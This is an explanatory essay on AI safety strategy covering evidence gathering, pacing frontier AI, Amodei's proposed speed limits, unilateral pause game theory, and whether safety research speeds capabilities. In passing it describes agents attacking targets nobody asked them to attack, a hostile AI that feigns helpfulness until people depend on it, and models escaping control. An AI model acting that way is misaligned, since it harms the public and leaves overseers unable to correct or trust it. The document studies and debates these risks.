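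But some of the evidence may disappear. Many business customers use AI under zero-data-retention agreements, which require the AI company to delete every exchange. If an AI did something terrible in a customer's system, investigators might never find out whether the AI or a person was responsible. Karnofsky suggests keeping records in a secure place for a limited time, or offering customers extra usage if they share some data. He thinks people who want drastic regulation should care more than anyone about these dull details, because they are hoping for an event that changes people's minds.

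Competition makes even this compromise difficult. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, cites the reversal in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* as an example of safety policies yielding to competitive pressure.

Researchers may also have nothing alarming to show. Karnofsky says that if a hostile AI never misbehaved, they might find hints of deceptive thinking inside its network, but probably nothing that would convince anyone else. Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a response. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and "it doesn't seem to have much effect". A documented incident would be harder to ignore than his opinion, but he thinks the world did nothing to follow up even on COVID.

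### When mitigation keeps the choice open

Evidence is useful only if people can still change course when they get it. Option value is the extra value of being able to act, learn and choose again, compared with having to make a final choice at the start.

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI, as companies now build it, is safe. Carrying on is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, while stopping is worth 0. Someone who had to make a final decision today would stop, because carrying on is worth −50 on average. But if they could carry on for a while, find out for certain whether AI was dangerous and stop in time if it was, the average would be 50, so the option to choose again would be worth 50.

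In practice, people might not notice the danger, or might notice it but be unable to stop. The table shows how safety work could affect the chance of each, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Chance of noticing a real danger | Chance of still being able to stop | Average value of carrying on for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 80% | 90% | 22 |
| Safety work improves detection | 90% | 90% | 31 |
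| Safety work improves detection but makes people more dependent on AI | 90% | 70% | 13 |

Carrying on for now is better than stopping today only if the two chances multiply to more than 50%. Better detection raises the value of the option, but in the last row people lose more by becoming dependent than they gain from the better warning.

Mitigation can create that dependence by working well. People give more responsibility to a model that behaves well, whether it is friendly or waiting for a chance to do harm. Karnofsky imagines a hostile AI so helpful that it ends up writing everyone's code, at which point "things are over before they start". A technique that makes a model seem reliable enough to run a power grid increases dependence in a way that logging the model's actions does not, so the technique needs to come with a way to run the grid without the model.

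Restraint can also keep options open. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its research into more capable AI and move the staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. If other companies don't follow, it would resume training. The company could define the pause on its own, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was influencing anyone, and Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

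### Carlsmith's letter

Carlsmith described his move to Anthropic as a choice he could revisit. He wasn't sure it was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. He was going to help design the document setting out Claude's character and how it should behave, and he wanted to see how his theories about alignment worked in practice.

The letter announces his new job, but it is extremely pessimistic. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy "the entire future of the human species", and thought Anthropic might well play an important part in the catastrophe. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

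He had spent much of the previous year working out the best plan he could. His summary was that humanity must either get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem. Humanity would be lucky if controlling a superintelligence turned out not to require rapid scientific progress. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems they had little experience with, whose work they would increasingly struggle to check and which might be working against them. Developing the plan in detail had made him more pessimistic.

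Carlsmith then went through the general objections to joining an AI company. He accepted more of them than he rejected.

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good, partly by speeding up the race | He tentatively disagrees, but is less sure than he would like to be |
| People should work on restraint, and do it from outside the companies | He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but not that everyone should work on it or that outsiders always do it better |
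| Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent | He accepts this as a real cost and adds to it anyway |
| Employees can't speak freely | He partly accepts this; Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but not his other writing |
| Colleagues and money will distort his views | He accepts the risk; he published his main views before joining and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree |
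| Joining looks like an endorsement | He does trust Anthropic more than some of its competitors, but the letter lists his disagreements so that nobody overestimates his support |

Carlsmith also discussed an objection to the job itself, that a dangerous AI might simply disobey the document describing how it should behave, so a better document wouldn't help. On this view, the hard part is building an AI that obeys even an instruction as easy to write as "Do not take over the world." He gave this argument some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

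In response to Carlsmith's answer about money, one reader asked why somebody who might have to judge whether Claude was safe would accept shares in the company, since he could lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He had decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and he might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee thought that friends, status and a secure job distorted his own judgement far more than his shares did.

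These pressures matter because they can turn a reversible choice into a permanent one. Carlsmith said he would leave if he could no longer write as he wanted or concluded that joining had been a mistake, but leaving may be harder after several years, when an employee has more money, friends and past decisions to defend. Anthropic could likewise find it harder to leave the race. Carlsmith thought the company might one day have to drop out, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He was wary of any case for working there that depended on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

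### If worried people left

Carlsmith thinks the only serious reason to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway. The strength of that reason depends on what would happen if the people who fear AI stopped helping to build it.

Karnofsky expects that if all of them left at once, AI progress would slow only slightly. Other companies would take the investment and hire much of the talent, so the main effect would be losing people who work on AI capabilities because they care about safety. He would welcome the slower progress but expects the overall result to be bad. He thinks the slowdown would have been larger ten years ago, though still moderate.

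If a fifth of the researchers who make AI more capable left, and companies replaced 80% of them with equally good people, the field would lose only 4% of its researchers. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, progress that would have taken 36 months would then take 37.5.

| Share of leavers replaced | Fall in the speed of progress | Delay to 36 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
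| None | 20% | 9 months |
| Half | 10% | 4 months |
| 80% | 4% | 1.5 months |

The benefit of the delay has to be weighed against the loss of careful people. If each extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, a delay of 1.5 months lowers it by 0.75 points. The departures still do harm overall if the companies become careless enough to raise the risk by more than that. If nobody replaced the people who left, the delay would lower the risk by 4.5 points, and the companies would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit.

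Replaceability also weakens the case for staying. If Anthropic could easily have found someone almost as good as Carlsmith, his joining made it only slightly safer. Defenders can fairly say that some safety researchers are unusually hard to replace, but they have to show it, because safety and capabilities researchers come from the same labour market.

The table also leaves out what people say when they leave. Mowshowitz thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works, while Karnofsky doubts that much would change if everyone in the industry said publicly what they thought. Irving's pause avoids some of the replacement problem, because the researchers would stay where they were and competitors couldn't hire them.

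Karnofsky's strongest claim is that AI companies aren't caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that littering is wrong even if your own litter makes little difference, because everyone would be better off if people who think like you stopped. But he thinks many of those racing to build AI don't want to slow down, whatever others do, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care. He says that trying to kill a tiger that is trying to kill you isn't a failure to cooperate. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about companies that would push ahead regardless.

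In the discussion of *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities thought the work was probably good overall because it gave Anthropic more influence, but counted the acceleration as a downside. The employee would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way.

In July 2025, Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the leaders of rival companies might be more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky replied that he had a fairly good idea of what the major players said in private, and that he would be embarrassed if they all secretly wanted to slow down. More than a year later, several leading companies publicly called for slower progress.

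### The race to the top

Amodei restated his theory of a race to the top in November 2026. Besides the competition for recruits, he expects rivals to use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and sometimes to match its practices to win customers or good press. Detailed public reports about risk also help society oversee the whole industry. He concludes that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He said the theory did not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI.

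He admits that leading also speeds up the field, but says the strategy would still work to some extent if Anthropic were behind. He acknowledges many mistakes, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The claim that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk is very hard to check because nobody can observe the world without the company. Carlsmith tried to imagine that world and felt worse about it than about the real one. He added that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

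Zarkesh once believed in the strategy. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, then resigned about three months before publishing his letter on November 26, 2026. He is confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and the problem he describes begins with that good intention. If you believe your company is the most likely to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

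In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to distil (to train their own models on those models' outputs).

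Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit. It has published valuable alignment research, raised awareness of the risks and helped politicians with regulation. More recently it brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. These sacrifices suggest that the company will sometimes risk its position. But he still finds it hard to believe that Anthropic has done more good than harm.

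His most original point is that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and China. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so the more its staff trust its competitors, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. He believes this incentive has created hostility that makes cooperation more difficult, and says he didn't see how much it had affected his own reasoning until he left.

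Karnofsky could be right that many rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, but an Anthropic employee is badly placed to judge that, especially if the answer determines whether the job is defensible. Zarkesh's main evidence that rivals may be more cooperative is that OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses without a promise that others would do the same. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and companies normally guard them closely. He calls the disclosure an olive branch, but notes that loss is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown based on loss.

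Vitalik has a more general objection, drawn from one of Alexander's own essays. Alexander recommended "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. The argument "We are the good guys, so we must lead" isn't asymmetric, because everyone in the race can make it with equal conviction. Publishing a safety technique comes much closer, since a rival who copies it becomes safer regardless of who the good guys are.

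## The view that mitigation needs a slowdown to be enough

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that investing in prevention was no longer enough to deal with the risks and that AI companies also had to slow down. Supporters of pacing agree with defenders of mitigation that safety work is useful, and with many critics that it is falling behind.

### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers,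 perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to measure part of the acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

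Faster capabilities growth is a problem if safety research doesn't speed up as much. Suppose AI would have become dangerous in 24 months at the old pace, and researchers need all 24 to prepare. If capabilities grow twice as fast, the researchers have only 12 months and get halfway. If AI also doubles the speed of their work, they still finish in time. The case for pacing therefore depends on capabilities speeding up more than safety research, and METR's estimate covers only capabilities. Safety research seems likely to speed up less, because AI helps most with work whose results are easy to check, and nobody has an easy way to check whether a model is aligned.

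Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also give the public longer to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

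Someone could repeat this argument every year to put off slowing down, because the next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more. Amodei has to answer that the danger is now close enough to outweigh what researchers would learn by delaying a slowdown, so his case depends heavily on his forecast about the swarm.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other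 was doing. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, and in November he again rejected a full pause, partly because it would deprive people of the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

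Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing for a different reason. He thinks halting AI and then having to resume from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing lets people choose a speed, going faster when they are comfortable with security and slower when institutions can't cope. But he thinks "no one knows what that means" in practice. Until somebody defines it, opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed, and supporters can promise benefits that no real mechanism would provide.

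### From an essay to proposed laws

Many people in the industry already wanted something similar, including the more than 1,300 employees who had signed July's letter. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants to pace too. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' losses, which could be one basis for shared limits. For instance, companies could agree to a simple rule that none of them will train a model with a loss below a certain figure before a certain date.

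Amodei also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says advocated practices like embedded evaluators across the industry. He welcomed the White House's moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest start on his third step. But advocating these practices doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them, and Amodei asked for legislation in his November essay.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants the law to do:

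1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
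4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training and internal use is important, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during internal tests.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period. He also wants American states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

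Anthropic has started following parts of this framework voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It has also postponed its next model's pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage of training) from November to January, and will postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

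Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The newspaper attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He also says nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that didn't go along with the others could endanger the public.

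His laws may be a long way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Democrats would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate.

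### How much time the measures would gain

A waiting period slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next, because researchers keep using the old model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the previous one. A 14-day wait then delays the company by a little under five days, because its researchers work at two-thirds of the speed they could have reached. Over six generations, the delays add up to four weeks. A 90-day wait would delay the company by 30 days per generation, or about six months in all.

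In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) made more detailed estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a stricter measure, under which a company could use at most 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
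|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when self-improving AI advances extremely fast |

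These figures come from a single group that wants a much stronger slowdown, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. He assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which he calls generous. Postponing pre-training adds so little delay in his model because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

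Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but by these estimates the measures Anthropic has adopted would gain weeks, and the waiting period he recommends would gain months. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the remaining time would have to come from his fifth principle, the limit on the whole industry's pace, which is the hardest of his principles to define.

Amodei's preferred way of doing this, as Lifland understands it, is to block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved enough to match. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a similar scheme. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that it wouldn't cause harm or escape control. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.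 Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. Thieves might also steal a company's research methods before it had built anything dangerous.

His more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects the result to be safetywashing, with companies carrying on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland agrees that such disputes are unavoidable, but he would still give the government the power to block models because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits to the public.

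Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research could be applied without judging whether a model is safe. Companies would regularly report how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the reports. In one of their examples, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the small share for other research, including safety, nearly triples. The company would have more to sell while it slowed down, which might make the cap easier to accept. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and much safety work also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean say that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

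American companies may also worry that China would catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If both countries used 64% of their computing power for capabilities research and only the United States cut its share to 19%, it would still have about 2.7 times as much as China for that purpose. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities. Amodei would tighten those controls, stop China from using foreign data centres remotely and crack down on distillation.

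Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown at home could be enough, although Amodei doesn't say so directly.

### If others don't slow down

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin gave an early warning that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company that fears AI then has to decide what to do if its rivals carry on, which is the subject of Alexander's *Against SURA*.

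He divides the possible strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, find ways to increase human intelligence, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Plan C is his fallback if the world fails to agree on a pause. The leading safety-minded companies would stop together, "burn the lead" on alignment research, and release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before the others caught up.

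Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation. A single company might lead its rivals by six months, or a pair of companies by two. They could count on less time than that, because they wouldn't know exactly how far behind their rivals were. If a two-month lead were uncertain by a month either way, they could count on only one month.

Alexander says that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT alarmed the public, but he now thinks they have gone too far.

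People who hold the position Alexander calls SURA say that companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. They say these companies' employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. They also say a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if China keeps racing. Alexander complains that they have no plan for what happens next.

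Mowshowitz replies that campaigning for Plan A usually also helps Plan C. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to improve its chances. For example, a few resignations might persuade a company to take alignment more seriously without depriving it of the staff it needs.

According to Irving, Alexander argued against the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's own version, the company resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or its smaller experiments as well, and could later adjust its definition of a pause to fit what other companies and countries were doing.

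A simple game with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. A safety-minded company has a small lead over one rival. The chance of a good outcome is 80% if both stop, and 20% if the company stops for good while the rival races on. Under Plan C, the chance is 40% whether or not the rival would also stop if the company did, because the rival doesn't see the company stop until the end. If the company pauses and then resumes, it loses part of its lead and the chance drops to 35%.

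| The company's choice | Rival that stops if it sees the company stop | Rival that races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Plan C | 40% | 40% |
| Stop for good | 80% | 20% |
| Pause, then resume if the rival races on | 80% | 35% |

If *q* is the chance that the rival would follow, stopping permanently gives a good outcome with probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which is better than Plan C when *q* is above a third. Irving's pause gives a good outcome with probability 0.35 + 0.45*q*, which is better than Plan C when *q* is above a ninth. So a company could have good reason to try the pause even if it thought its rival very unlikely to follow.

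Alexander could also consider a rival who would sign a mutual pause without anyone stopping first. A company facing that rival gains nothing by stopping early, because it can negotiate while keeping its lead. So the disagreement is partly about whether rivals need to see a company stop before they will believe it is willing to pause.

The table also assumes that the company can tell how its rival has responded. Irving argues against Alexander that such evidence is ambiguous, so a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to get from a company than an outright pause. The same ambiguity is a problem for Irving's own plan. Suppose the company's judgement is no better than a coin toss. It then gives up half the time on a rival that would have stopped, and keeps waiting half the time for one that never will. The chances in the last row fall to 57.5% and 27.5%, and the conditional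 pause is never the best choice. Plan C is better when *q* is below a third, and stopping for good is better when it is above.

Plan C needs the same kind of judgement at a worse moment. The leading companies would have to agree that AI had nearly reached superintelligence, trust one another to stop, and guess when the next company would catch up.

Vitalik Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to racing, and his objection concerns what happens before that moment. In the table's terms, the safety-minded companies give up the 80% they could have had with a rival who would have followed them. He also applies a version of the Golden Rule, that you should treat others in a way that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails that test if every company thinks it is the careful one. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view, and thinks anyone who is more confident than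 that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies may fail to stop together. But he doesn't think that someone who has tried and failed to strike a bargain should then press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

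Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, so that it can seize power before another country does. In another, citizens plan to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promise to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward these citizens or arrest them too.

A company that builds a superintelligence it can't control endangers its own side as much as the other. Pace's examples capture this danger and Alexander's leave it out, since a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to kill everyone in Ukraine. But the Mexican government in Pace's example has the power to arrest both groups, and a government that could stop every AI company would have no need for Plan C. The United States could perhaps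 stop American companies, but nobody can stop every company in the world.

Lifland would apply something like Irving's approach to countries. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If they are right and both governments agree, *q* may be fairly high.

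### Who should set the pace

Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei believes what he writes but shouldn't be the one to set the pace. He argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and that the company would revise the plan if it got in the way. The government would make other companies adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. Karpf would rather regulators acted without the industry's help, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively.

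Some of this applies less well to the November essay, in which Amodei asks for government testing, a power to block models and no weakening of liability. A waiting period would also hurt the company with the best new model most. But a limit on the whole industry's pace could help whichever company is ahead at the start keep its lead.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and threatens enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its employees and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same will probably depend on the company's own backers for the money. Karpf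 is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's work so far partly supports him. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the reasoning. However, METR did publish its estimate shortly after Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A captured evaluator would probably not have said so. METR's independence may be harder to keep if it ever finds something that would require Anthropic to stop.

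rahulxyz gives an older example of the gap between the companies' words and their actions. Amodei once said on a podcast that companies shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than their competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 and claimed it was better than GPT-4, forum users who remembered such statements were confused. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, since a better model isn't necessarily a much bigger one. The charge that the companies began pursuing recursive self-improvement as soon as it looked possible is more serious, and METR's estimate is consistent with it.

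Anthropic's delays came after rahulxyz's post. A company that cared only about speed wouldn't have postponed training its next model just as it was going public. But if Lifland is roughly right, the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay that made it lose its lead.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes taking the decision away from AI companies and giving it to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Its members wouldn't own shares in Anthropic or hope for a job there, and they would have a better claim than any chief executive to speak for the people at risk. But the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions, including the governments that most want to win the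 race.

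## Does safety research bring forward capabilities and releases?

Critics say that safety research speeds up AI development, a charge that covers two separate effects. Some safety techniques may make models more capable. For example, a model that follows instructions better is also more useful. Other techniques may lead to an earlier release by fixing a fault that was holding a model back from the market, without adding to its capabilities.

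### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's ratings. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people rather than an artificial substitute. RLHF later became a standard part of training chatbots, including ChatGPT.

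In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended this work, arguing that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice, and that several more ambitious methods use the same parts. He accepted that RLHF made AI more useful but thought it had sped up progress only slightly. His "wild" guess was that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more abrupt.

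Oliver Habryka was baffled by this. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw from GPT-3. He thought it had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat format and to a public that hadn't noticed how good the models had become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that somebody else would soon have used RLHF anyway.

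Habryka saw Microsoft's later Bing chatbot, with its hostile "Sydney" personality, as a test. It had apparently been trained for months without RLHF, and he considered it commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since two earlier models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion of new investment was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at building such systems. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean that RLHF brought powerful AI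 forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Neither estimate is negligible compared with the two to four weeks that Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to gain. But both men were guessing, and their figures don't count any safety benefit from RLHF. Christiano thought the better argument for harm was that people worried about AI had helped train language models at all.

### Easy problems and hard ones

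A 2024 post on LessWrong went much further and called for AI safety research to stop. It argued that the field was still solving easy problems, that companies building more capable AI got the results for free, and that the research was speeding them up.

Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, replied that people generally solve hard problems by solving related easy ones first. He asked readers to imagine having to land rockets on barges before anyone had invented, and seen the failures of, PID controllers, which keep a machine on course by continually correcting its errors. One critic doubted that a system that learns and changes itself is comparable to a rocket. Another accepted that research usually makes progress towards its goal, but found it odd that hardly anyone could explain how today's work on tuning and interpreting language models would lead to safe superhuman AI. This critic also wanted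 a stricter test, that safety research should speed up working alignment more than it speeds up dangerous AI.

Suppose that dangerous AI is 100 months away and alignment is 130 months away, which leaves a gap of 30 months. A project that speeds up alignment research by 10% and capabilities by 1% cuts the gap to about 19 months. The gap would grow only if the project sped up capabilities by more than 13%.

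One commenter thought an effect that large was very unlikely, because at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was equally good at it, progress would speed up by less than 10%, and their accidental contribution should be smaller still. This is a good argument about typical research, but headcount is a poor guide to the effect of a technique that happens to remove a commercial bottleneck, which is what Habryka believed RLHF had done.

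Kwa challenged his critics to pick two 2024 projects at random from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and show that they did more harm than good by making AI more usable. One critic largely agreed that such projects could do much less harm than aligning a company's own models for release, though the original post had condemned both kinds of work.

### What safety scores track

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a way to separate safety research from capabilities research by measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. Each model's capabilities score was its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.

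They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with safer models higher, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, −100% that one reverses the other, and zero that they are unrelated. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
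|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Answering expert science questions, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 77.7% |
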